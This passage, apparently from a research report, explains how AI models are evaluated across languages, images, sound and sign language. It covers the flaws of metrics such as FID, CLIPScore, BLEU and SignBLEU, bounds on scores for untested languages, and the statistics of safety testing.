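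AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) describes some of the failures. In Japanese, the letter "Q" and the number 9 can both sound like *kyū*, so an agent can look up the wrong booking code. Some agents transcribed a name in the local script and couldn't match it to a record in Latin letters. WER counts such a mistake as one wrong word among many, but the mistake can make the whole call fail. Agents also used the wrong level of politeness or the wrong verb form for the speaker's gender. No transcript-based metric would weight these errors more heavily than a slip in a greeting.

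No system passed more than 12% of the scenarios in all nine languages, and Cartesia passed 7%. A system that passed 70% of scenarios in each language, with unrelated failures, would pass only about 4% in all nine (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). For someone who runs a service in one language, the accuracy for that language is more useful than the combined figure.

The scores also need caution because the callers are simulated. If the simulated caller speaks Japanese less clearly than English, the agent's Japanese score will fall for a reason unrelated to the agent. Recordings of real callers would help to separate the agent's failings from the effects of unclear synthetic speech. They would be even more necessary for a Bemba version, because to simulate callers a developer would first have to find a synthetic voice that Bemba speakers accept.

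## Scoring images, video, sound and sign language

A program can check whether a voice agent changed a caller's flight, and some tasks with images, sound and signing are just as easy to score. If a model has to name the animal in a photo or choose the right answer to a question about a chart, its score is the share of correct answers. According to *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (Jiang, Leong and colleagues, 2025), researchers score sign recognition in much the same way. The scoring adds little error, though the questions and pictures may still suit one culture better than another.

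Open-ended output is much harder to score. Many different pictures of a wedding can be good, so comparing an image with a single reference would be a poor test of its quality. Most metrics instead use a neural network to turn the output into a list of numbers, called features, and calculate a score from them. The score can reflect only what the features record, just as a COMET score depends on its encoder.

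### Comparing two sets of images

The best-known example is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from 2017. It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. Inception-v3, a network trained to sort about a million photos into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 features. A program then compares the averages and the variation of these features in the two sets:

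FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the lists of average features for the real and generated images. C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, tables that show how much each feature varies and how it varies with the others. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. A lower score is better, and 0 means the averages and the variation match exactly.

With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1, FID is 1² + 1² = 2.

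Two very different sets can also have an FID of 0. Suppose the feature is 3 in half of the generated images and 7 in the other half. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, as in the real images, even if most real images have values near 5. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) moved four clusters of simulated points apart while keeping the overall average and variation fixed, and the Fréchet distance stayed at zero. They also found that the Inception features of 30,000 real photos form many clusters, so the problem can arise in practice.

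FID scores also conflict with human judgments. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, had more than 1,000 people judge whether images were real or generated. The generated images came from 41 generators, each trained on one of four image collections. On three of the collections, people most often mistook images from diffusion models for real photos, but FID often ranked GANs, an older type of generator, above them. Diffusion models build an image by removing noise in steps. On the fourth collection, portraits, diffusion models and GANs fooled people about equally often.

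Stein and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image affected FID most. In portraits, these parts were typically outside the face. In images of bedrooms, FID depended mainly on the single object that matched the ImageNet category Inception had predicted.

Jayasumana and colleagues ran a simpler test with two versions of an image generator called Muse. One version ran all its refinement steps, and the other stopped early, which made its images worse. People preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9%, but the shortened version had the better FID (18.42 against 21.40, where lower is better). The test covered only one pair of models, but the researchers knew in advance which should produce better images.

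### What has replaced FID

Stein and colleagues instead recommended features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels. Jayasumana and colleagues recommended features from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and combined them with a distance that doesn't assume the features follow a bell curve. Their metric, CMMD, ranked the two versions of Muse correctly.

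FID is still widely used. *M3-Score* (2026) describes it as the score researchers report most often for synthetic medical images. Other papers report it alongside a newer metric, such as the DINOv2 version of the same distance in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026).

On ImageNet, FID no longer separates good generators from perfect ones. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 between real ImageNet photos in the training set and real ones outside it. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, so by this measure their images are more realistic than real photos, although people can still tell them apart. Yang and colleagues reached 0.72 by training a generator directly to lower its FID. When they trained generators on newer features, the images looked better but the FID was worse.

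They proposed averaging over six networks, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Raw distances can't be averaged, because real photos score 56.87 with one of the networks and 0.04 with another, according to *AdvFD* (2026). Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the distance for real photos:

ratio = distance of generated images from the training photos / distance of other real photos from the training photos

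A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training photos as other real photos are. An FID of 0.72 gives a ratio of 0.72/1.68 = 0.43 for Inception alone, but Yang and colleagues' best average ratio across all six networks was 1.89.

As with COMET, developers can train on this score, and doing so may raise the score more than it improves the images. To address this, *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains on three of the networks and reports a separate average for the other three.

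These results all concern ImageNet. A generator scores well when its images resemble ImageNet's photos, but a good score is weak evidence that it can produce a convincing image of a street in Dhaka.

### Sound and video

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) use the same formula with different features. FAD originally took its features from VGGish, a network trained to label the soundtracks of YouTube videos, while FVD uses I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in short clips. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) pairs FAD with the CLAP Score, which rates how well a sound fits a written description.

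A network trained to tell a guitar from a barking dog may record little about whether the guitar is in tune. Similarly, features learned for telling swimming from dancing may not capture a wrong handshape. Researchers have nevertheless used Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which relies on such features, to score generated signing. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) object in *SiLVERScore* that FVD measures physical similarity rather than meaning.

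### CLIPScore and captions in other languages

FID doesn't measure whether an image shows what the user asked for. The usual metric for that is CLIPScore, which can also rate a caption written for an existing image. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training gives an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) gives the formula:

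CLIPScore = 2.5 × cos(c, v)

The metric compares the caption's vector with the image's by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and negative values count as 0. The metric multiplies this value by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. It needs no reference caption, so anyone can apply it to any image and caption.

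The original CLIP learned mainly from English captions. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) tested 11 CLIP models, some of them multilingual, on the names of ImageNet categories in 100 languages. All 11 models failed in lower-resource languages. If a model's text encoder can't represent Swahili captions, the model may score a correct one no higher than a wrong one.

In *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025) tested newer multilingual versions of CLIP. They found almost no human-rated captions in languages other than English, so they machine-translated rated English captions into nine languages and kept the original ratings. The best multilingual model's scores had a Spearman correlation with the ratings of 0.82 in English and at least 0.80 in every other language.

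That is encouraging, but all nine languages have plenty of text, even Dutch and Korean, which Gomes and colleagues class as low-resource. The researchers also filtered out poor translations, and a rating of an English caption can't reflect a mistake that appears only in its Korean translation.

A second test used captions originally written in five languages. The score had to be higher for images that matched the caption than for images that didn't. The table shows the percentage of correct results on the harder version of this test.

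| Language | Multilingual CLIP | Multilingual CLIP with extra training | English CLIP, caption translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 87.0 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 83.3 | 81.2 |
| Mandarin | 80.1 | 81.3 | 79.9 |
| Tamil | 74.7 | 77.5 | 85.3 |
| Swahili | 65.3 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Average | 77.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 |

Gomes and colleagues conclude that translating captions into English first has no practical advantage. However, the overall figures they give for this test are identical to the Mandarin ones. The averages in the last row, calculated from their results, put translation slightly ahead. It leads by about eight points in Tamil and five in Swahili, the two languages where the multilingual models did worst. Translating first may therefore be a better way to score captions in these two languages, although any translation errors will affect the score.

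### Pictures of other places

An English caption can also describe something that the features represent poorly. *DIG In* (2023) tested whether image generators do equally well for different parts of the world. Its regional measure, as *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) explains, compares generated images of an object in a region, such as a stove in Africa, with real photos of that object from the same region. The balanced reference set has about 29,000 photos of 27 objects in six regions.

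The comparison produces two numbers, precision and coverage. Precision measures realism as the share of generated images whose features are close to those of a real photo. Coverage measures diversity as the share of real photos whose features are close to those of a generated image. A generator that always produces the same realistic image of a hut would have high precision and low coverage.

*DIG In* found that generators often produced less realistic and less varied images for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. It also found that geographic representation had worsened as image quality improved, so a developer who tracked only overall quality would have missed the decline. The generators it tested are long out of date, so the size of the gap may be quite different today. Precision and coverage, its measures of realism and variety, also depend on a feature network. If the network records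 little of what distinguishes one African house from another, both measures may be inaccurate.

*CulturalFrames* (2025) tested image-scoring metrics on culturally specific prompts. The best metric's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.42 between different people's ratings. That metric prompts a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. CLIPScore did consistently worse, and every metric did poorly on image quality.

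*Culture in Action* (2025) compared metrics on images of social activities from different cultures. The usual metrics of image-text fit all correlated below 0.15 with people's ratings. Two vision-language models given the same questions as the human raters reached 0.10 and 0.20. The paper's own metric, which also lowers the score for exaggerated or invented cultural details, reached 0.42 and 0.47 with the same two models. A metric that measures only fit might give a higher score to a picture in which everyone at a family dinner wears ceremonial dress.

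Vision-language judges seem to do better on general prompts. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that one judge's ratings matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other's, both on whether an image fitted the prompt and on whether it was attractive. However, the judge scored visible defects, including unreadable text, too leniently. That would be a serious weakness for someone generating posters in Amharic or Khmer.

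### Translating signing into text

Sign languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, and signers use their face, mouth, head and body as well as their hands. In American Sign Language (ASL), for example, shaking the head while signing "understand" can mean "don't understand". When a system translates signing into written text, researchers usually score the text with BLEU and ignore the video.

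Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, showed how much BLEU depends on wording. They had a language model rephrase four systems' translations of weather forecasts in German Sign Language. The best system's BLEU score fell from 28.2 to 12.7. When they compared the rephrased text with eleven differently worded references, the score rose to 34.2.

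Most of the language models that Yazdani and colleagues used as judges rated the rephrased versions higher, possibly because a language model had written them. The judges also penalized small invented details only lightly when the sentences were fluent. If the reference leaves out something that the signer expressed with a headshake, comparing texts cannot reveal the omission.

Phoenix-2014T, the most widely used test of sign language translation, consists of weather forecasts and contains only 1,066 different signs. A good score on it doesn't show that a system would understand a patient describing pain.

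In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues noted that nobody had reported how well automatic scores for sign-to-text translation agree with human ratings. Researchers do collect such ratings. For *ReSCUE* (2026), four deaf signers recorded 60 sentences, and eight hearing people responded to the systems' translations. The hearing people rated the text's clarity, while the signers rated the translation by whether the response made sense. Ratings like these could also be used to check automatic scores such as BLEU.

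### Scoring generated signing

A system that produces signing usually outputs a moving skeleton or an avatar, so there is no text to score. The common solution is back-translation, in which another model translates the signing into text and BLEU compares that text with the original sentence.

Imai and colleagues give an example of how this can hide an error. In ASL, the direction of the hand movement in "give" shows who gives to whom. If a system meant to sign "Mary gave John a book" reverses the movement, it signs that John gave Mary a book. A back-translation model that ignores direction may still produce the more likely sentence, "Mary gave John a book", and BLEU then gives the incorrect signing a perfect score.

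Back-translation can also give good signing a low score. When Jiang and colleagues back-translated skeletons taken from videos of real signers, the BLEU score was only 15, although deaf raters gave the same skeletons an average of 77 out of 100. Research groups often train their own back-translation models, and few publish them, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

Other systems produce glosses, written labels for signs such as RAIN. A single row of glosses for the hands leaves out everything on the face and can't show the two hands making different signs at the same time. *SignBLEU* (Kim, Huerta-Enochian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric that keeps this information in a grid, with a row for each part of the body. The forecast below is invented and simplified.

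| Part of the body | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, both versions | TODAY | RAIN | TOMORROW | SNOW |
| Eyebrows, both versions | raised | | raised | |
| Head, reference | | | | shake |
| Head, system's output | | shake | | |

The reference means "It will rain today, but it won't snow tomorrow," while the output means "It won't rain today, but it will snow tomorrow." BLEU on the hand glosses is still 100, because the glosses for both are identical.

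SignBLEU counts matches along the rows, as BLEU does, and also within the columns:

SignBLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ ln pₙ + Σ wₘ ln pₘ)

BP and pₙ are the same as in BLEU, with signals in place of words. Each pₘ is the share of the output's groups of m simultaneous signals that match the reference. The w's are weights. The simplest version that uses columns counts single signals and simultaneous pairs. All seven signals in the output match. Of its three pairs, TODAY with raised eyebrows and TOMORROW with raised eyebrows match, but RAIN with a headshake doesn't. With equal weights, the score is exp(½ ln 1 + ½ ln ⅔) ≈ 0.82, or 82 out of 100.

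SignBLEU therefore detects the error, but still gives a high score to a forecast that is wrong about both days. It also needs separate annotations for each part of the body, which few sign language datasets have.

Kim and colleagues had four native signers rank Korean Sign Language videos by their similarity to a reference video. On 115 easy questions, BLEU computed on the hands matched their rankings best, and the signers said afterwards that they could have ignored the face on almost all of these. On 32 hard questions, where the videos shared nearly all their hand signs, versions of SignBLEU that covered the whole body matched the rankings better. SignBLEU also best matched the ratings that 18 evaluators gave to 53 machine translations, which two signers had performed on video.

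The choice of version matters, however. Kim and colleagues suggest the simple version in the example as a default. They also tested how closely metrics for the signing tracked BLEU on the matching text, using German, Korean and American Sign Language. In all three, the default tracked text BLEU less closely than the best form of BLEU on glosses did, whether the default counted the whole body or only the hands.

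SiLVERScore, from Imai and colleagues, scores signing video against text without using glosses or back-translation. Like CLIPScore, it has two encoders, here one for the video and one for the text. In 99% of comparisons, a video with its correct text scored higher than a video with a random text. BLEU on back-translations gave the correct pair the higher score in 72% to 95% of comparisons on the German data, depending on the length of the word sequences being matched.

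Telling a forecast from another chosen at random is fairly easy, though, and the experiments don't measure how often SiLVERScore catches a reversed "give". SiLVERScore's scores were unrelated to how expressively people signed (correlation −0.004), whereas BLEU scores fell with more expressive signing. Imai and colleagues present this as robustness but acknowledge that it doesn't show the metric takes expression into account. A metric that ignored the face could give the same result. No signers rated the videos. The metric also translates the text into English and needs separate training for each dataset.

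### What deaf signers' ratings show

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest check against deaf signers' ratings. Thirteen native signers gave 11,471 ratings of skeletons in the sign languages of German-, French- and Italian-speaking users. Some skeletons came from videos of real signers, and the rest came from three systems. Two were versions of sign.mt, which looked up signs in a dictionary and joined them. The third, Sockeye, was a neural network that generated the movements directly.

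The table shows Spearman correlations with the average human rating, first for all systems together and then within each one. The hands-only distance measures how far the hands are from those of a real signer after aligning the two in time. The likelihood is the probability that the back-translation model assigns to the original sentence.

| Metric | All systems | sign.mt, first version | sign.mt, second version | Sockeye |
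|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-only distance | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Older distance metric, more of the body | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Back-translation with BLEU | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation with likelihood | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| SignCLIP features, signing against text | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| One rater with another | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

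Within each system, the hands-only distance was a poor guide to which translations were better, and the likelihood did best. Across all the systems together, the hands-only distance appears to agree with raters almost as well as they agree with each other, but a metric can get a high overall correlation just by scoring Sockeye's output below sign.mt's. Raters gave Sockeye an average of 5 out of 100, and the two versions of sign.mt 22 and 30.

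A metric that ignores the face probably did well overall because most of the translations were so poor that errors in the hands decided the ratings. Kim and colleagues' results on easy and hard questions suggest that the face will matter more as systems improve, so a metric that works now could become misleading.

The first version of sign.mt scored 3.46 on BLEU and Sockeye scored 3.44, so BLEU hardly distinguished them. SignCLIP, a version of CLIP for signing, scored both versions of sign.mt higher on average than the real signers. SignCLIP's training data didn't include Swiss German Sign Language, which accounted for most of the ratings.

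Most human evaluations of sign-language systems in 2026 have been small. Five professional signers compared avatars on 20 sentences for *SeRV* (2026), and four fluent signers rated 15 sentences for *RoboSTAR* (2026), a system for humanoid robots. For *SignGPT* (2026), 12 deaf ASL users rated responses to 1,000 signed questions. All three studies concern ASL. They can show which system signers prefer, but those preferences alone don't validate a metric.

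### How far better features help

There is good evidence that newer, more general features agree better with human judgments. Stein and colleagues found that FID conflicted with human judgments of realism, and replacing Inception with DINOv2 resolved the conflict. In English tests by Gomes and colleagues, CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.77 with a small early CLIP model to 0.83 with a larger one trained on over ten times as much data.

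These gains were measured on photos and captions similar to the networks' training data. *M3-Score* argues that CLIP's features don't capture the medical information needed to assess whether a scan shows realistic anatomy or disease. A developer who replaces FID with CMMD for X-rays may therefore still be relying on an unsuitable network.

In sign language, features that work well on one set of recordings can be useless on another, even in the same language. Jiang and colleagues tested how well SignCLIP could find other recordings of the same ASL sign, and extra training on ASL raised its average precision from 50% to 91%. But when Imai and colleagues trained SignCLIP on two ASL collections and tested it on a third, its first choice was correct only about once in 33,000 searches.

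Yang and colleagues average over several networks, but this can't correct a weakness that all the networks share. Six networks trained on few pictures of Ethiopian weddings could all miss errors that an Ethiopian guest would notice at once. Averaging LLM judges has the same limit.

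## Drawing conclusions about languages nobody has tested

When a developer announces high scores in 15 languages, it is tempting to conclude that the model is good in general. The argument has three premises:

1. The model scored well in the languages where someone tested it.
2. Those scores reflect real quality.
3. The model does about as well in the languages nobody tested.

Even if every published score is accurate, the conclusion is wrong if the model does much worse in untested languages. Using the average for tested languages as the average for all languages assumes that scores are missing at random. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) explains that this means a value's chance of being missing does not depend on the value itself. He considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

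Researchers mostly test languages that have plenty of text and annotators who are easy to find. Models also learn from text, so a shortage of text in a language makes it less likely that a test exists and makes the model worse at that language. Results for tested languages are therefore not a reasonable guide to untested ones, whereas they would be if researchers chose languages at random.

### How much lower the missing scores may be

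*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six families of models on grammar in 101 languages. Each question is a pair of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model in each family, grouped by how much text each language has in Common Crawl.

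| Tokens of web text | Languages | Six models, before post-training | Six models, after post-training | Llama 3 8B | TinyAya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 74.1 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

(Post-training is the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. The last two columns show scores before it.)

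If researchers had tested only the 45 languages in the first two rows, they would have measured an average of 94.5%. The other 56 languages averaged 71.7%, and all 101 together averaged 81.9%.

The last row includes dead languages such as Gothic, which may exaggerate the gap for living ones. But a program built the questions from existing grammatical annotations, which most of the world's languages lack, so models may do even worse on languages outside the test. The results also depend on the method, since introducing each sentence with a phrase in its own language helped most in low-resource languages.

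An average is also a poor guide to the result for any one low-resource language. For Gemma 4, the standard deviation between languages was 0.7 points in the first row and 22.4 in the last.

Languages with more available text don't always score higher. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on translation for 43 Ghanaian languages, using an average of BLEU and chrF. Siwu, which has relatively few speakers, came first with 25.7, ahead of the much better-resourced Twi with 21.8. *Nsanku* suggests that the quality of the Bible translations used as references affected the scores, so Siwu's lead may not mean the models translate it better.

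### What the published scores can establish

Without any assumption about the untested languages, the published scores still limit what the overall average can be. Suppose a benchmark covers 15 of 100 languages, and a model averages 85% in them:

overall average = 0.15 × 85 + 0.85 × average in the untested languages

The average score in the untested languages could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall average lies between 12.75% and 97.75%. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of the languages are untested. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single number. Asking more questions in the same 15 languages would make their average of 85% more precise but would barely narrow the range.

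The range for the average score per user is narrower if the tested languages are widely spoken. If they cover 60% of users, and the model also averages 85% for those users, the average per user is between 0.6 × 85% = 51% and 51% + 40% = 91%.

Assumptions narrow the range further. In the next table, each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumption about the average in untested languages | Average per language | Average per user |
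|---|---|---|
| None | 12.75% to 97.75% | 51% to 91% |
| At least 25%, the result of guessing among four options | 34% to 97.75% | 61% to 91% |
| No higher than in tested languages | 34% to 85% | 61% to 85% |
| At most 20 points lower than in tested languages | 68% to 85% | 77% to 85% |
| The same as in tested languages | 85% | 85% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Even the 25% minimum can fail, because a model may not answer in the required form. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a test of school mathematics, models used the requested answer format 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi. The 20-point limit would have been wrong for the grammar test, where the 56 languages with less text averaged 22.8 points below the other 45.

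Even a wide range can settle some questions. If a service needs an average of at least 50% per user, the model passes even in the worst case, although it would then be useless to 40% of users. If the service needs 50% per language, the published scores can't show whether the model passes. One objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful, and Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran played down a similar proposal for surveys on those grounds.

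### Counting speakers or counting languages

Whether to average over users or languages depends on what one cares about. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, combine both options in one formula:

M = Σ dₗ × uₗ, where dₗ = nₗ^τ / Σ n^τ

Here uₗ is the score in language l divided by the best possible score, nₗ is the number of speakers, and dₗ is the language's weight. Both sums run over all languages. Every speaker counts equally if τ is 1, and every language counts equally if τ is 0.

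Suppose a system scores 0.9 in a language with 100 million speakers and 0.3 in a language with 1 million. M is 0.89 when τ is 1, 0.85 when τ is 0.5 and 0.60 when τ is 0. The scores and numbers of speakers are the same each time, so choosing τ is a value judgement. A company that wants to help as many people as possible has a reason to choose 1. An organisation that wants to keep small languages in use may prefer 0, although one speaker of the small language then counts as much as 100 speakers of the large one.

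The choice of weighting also changes which languages to improve first. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting languages by their number of speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, while weighting all languages equally favours those of small communities, such as Warlpiri and Northern Sámi. Weightings between these two favour languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yorùbá.

Adding up scores in this way assumes that a given score means the same thing in every language (measurement invariance). Blasi and colleagues also acknowledge that usefulness may not rise linearly with the score. Languages without results add nothing to M. In 2021, the established tests of whether one sentence follows from another covered at most 15 of about 6,500 languages, so even perfect scores in all 15 would have given an M of 0.002 with τ at 0. This figure is the lower end of the possible range, not an estimate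 of how well the systems worked.

### How tested languages can pick the wrong model

Suppose model A scores 90 in the tested languages and 40 elsewhere, while model B scores 86 and 60. A buyer who knows only the published scores picks A. If 60% of users speak a tested language, the averages per user are:

A: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70

B: 0.6 × 86 + 0.4 × 60 = 75.6

If B trails by 4 points in the tested languages, and 60% of users speak those languages, B still serves users better overall when it leads by more than 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 6 points in the untested ones. If every language counts equally and only 15 of 100 are tested, a lead of about 0.7 points is enough.

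The buyer doesn't know the hidden scores, though, and the published ones are still a reason to choose A. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. A buyer who chooses A could lose up to 37.6 points per user, if A scored 0 and B scored 100 in the untested languages. A buyer who chooses B could lose up to 42.4 points if those scores were reversed. Under this rule, A is therefore the choice until the buyer learns something about the other languages.

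On the grammar test, TinyAya, which Cohere designed for many languages, beat Llama 3 8B by half a point in the seven languages with the most text. Llama did better in every other group, by almost nine points in the third group. TinyAya's half-point lead could be due to chance, and Llama is more than twice as large. Still, someone who had tested only those seven languages would have had a reason to choose TinyAya.

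### How tests direct effort

Tests can also influence how developers improve their models. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer might adjust a model to a Hindi test until its score rises from 70 to 85, while Hindi speakers notice no improvement.

The streetlight effect is different. It is named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped it elsewhere. The model really does improve in Hindi, but the developer neglects a language that has no test, and the model stays poor in it. A new Hindi test could expose an inflated Hindi score, but not the neglect of the other language.

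There is some evidence of Goodhart's law in translation, where COMET overrated systems that developers had probably trained to score well on it. The evidence from school mathematics is less clear. When Enevoldsen and colleagues changed the names and numbers in widely used questions, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on average. Models may have memorised the original questions, which were in English, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because accuracy fell least in English (1.7 points) and most in Russian (5.5 points).

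Genetics research provides causal evidence of the streetlight effect. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) found that diseases for which early research had identified a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which early efforts had failed. To test whether the early findings caused this difference, the researchers used genetic similarities between humans and laboratory mice, which make some genes cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to their promise. In a laboratory experiment they also ran, revealing the value of one attractive project led to fewer breakthroughs.

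Most of the evidence about languages is correlational. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) found a correlation of 0.88 between the number of datasets for a language and the amount of translation research on it. Datasets may attract research, but research also produces datasets, and money may drive both. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicts the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers does.

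*Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a cycle in which datasets and research reinforce each other, but also gives examples of politics drawing attention to particular languages. Work on Arabic surged after the attacks of September 2001, and Ukrainian gained attention in 2022. Occhini and colleagues similarly link investment in some small European languages to the European Union's support for minority languages.

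The grammar test provides more direct evidence that work on some languages can harm others. Post-training relies mostly on data in well-resourced languages. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points in the languages with the most text and by 2.8 points in those with the least, but the latter started much closer to the 50% that guessing would achieve. The best-resourced group lost 7% of its margin over guessing, and the worst-resourced group lost 18%. Some of the loss may come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet scored plain sentences before post-training and sentences in a chat format afterwards. The result also doesn't show that developers chose their training languages because tests existed for them.

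### Predicting the missing scores

Researchers can estimate scores for untested languages without assuming that every language resembles the tested ones. A program learns from the tested languages how scores depend on features such as the amount of text, the script and the similarity to other languages, then uses those features to predict the score in a new language. The version in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) needs no text in the new language.

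Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) built such predictors for nine tasks in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*. They also asked ten translation researchers to estimate the BLEU scores for translating TED talks into English. Given the same information, the researchers were typically off by 7.3 points and the predictor by 6.0.

Researchers measure the error on new languages by hiding the results for some languages and having the program predict them. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) did this for 11 tasks with XLM-RoBERTa. The table compares the errors with those from predicting the average of the other languages.

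| Study | Task | Error of the predictor | Error of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Translating TED talks | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | 11 language tasks | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Enevoldsen and colleagues | School mathematics | 6.0 | about 9.8 |

(The studies use different scales and calculate errors differently, so the rows can't be compared with one another.)

Enevoldsen and colleagues provide the best recent case for prediction. They predicted results in 15 languages from the amount of web text, grammatical distance from English and features of each model. Adding results from just ten question templates in the new language reduced the error from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

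However, the language features explained 92% of the variation in how hard languages were for models overall, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. One model, Apertus-70B, was predicted to score 75% in English but scored 23%. Prediction is therefore better for identifying difficult languages than for choosing between two models. None of the 15 languages has as little text as Fongbe, and mathematics is a narrow test of whether a model is useful.

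Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Litmus (Re)Agent*. Their system, which uses GPT-4.1, searches research papers for related results and can run its own statistical models. Its average error was about 10 points out of 100, and 11.7 when it had results only from dissimilar languages. Such errors can be larger than the score itself. For example, the correct score for writing code from Nepali instructions was 1.5, while the average error on coding tasks was 14.2. On questions such as which model was best in a language, the system was right only 21.6% of the time. A newer model might do better, but Mittal and colleagues advise against replacing direct tests with predictions when the stakes are high.

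Researchers can measure a predictor's error only in languages that have tests. The error may be larger in languages without tests, which are the ones the predictor is meant for. Ahuja and colleagues examined this by hiding all the lower-resource languages at once. For XLM-RoBERTa, predictors trained on a single task then did worse than the simple average. Predictors that combined several tasks did better, but they had results from other tasks in the hidden languages, which wouldn't exist for a language without any tests.

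Old models may behave differently from current ones, but the failure has a plausible explanation. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024) found that the amount of training text mattered most in languages a model had seen in training, while script and language family mattered most in languages it hadn't. A rule learned from the first group may therefore not work for the second. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested models' knowledge about languages and tried to predict whether their accuracy would be high, medium or low in each language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.40 and 0.59.

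Predictions also inherit the weaknesses of the metric. A program trained on COMET scores would predict the COMET score for Fongbe rather than the quality of the translations, and COMET seems to rank Fongbe systems backwards.

Developers could also mislead readers by filling gaps in a results table with predictions. *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) criticises the similar practice of replacing missing survey data with artificial values. Developers could more safely use a prediction to narrow the range of possible averages. Suppose a program predicts an average of 55% in the 85 untested languages and is off by at most 12 points, about the error of Mittal and colleagues' system with dissimilar languages. The average over all 100 languages would then lie between 49% and 70%. This is much narrower than the original range of 12.75% to 97.75%, but the 12-point limit is an assumption about languages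 nobody has tested.

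## Deciding whether a model is safe or fit for use across populations

A range of possible scores doesn't tell a developer whether to release a model, or what to tell the people who will use it. For each language, one of three statements is true:

- The developer tested the model and it passed.
- The developer tested the model and found no problem.
- The developer didn't test the model.

A model passes only if it meets a standard that the developer set beforehand, on a test that can detect failures. Finding no failures isn't enough, because a small test can miss them. Suppose a developer sends a model 48 harmful requests in Telugu and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 6%. The test therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as about 6%, or one request in 17. When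 a model handles all n requests safely, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n.

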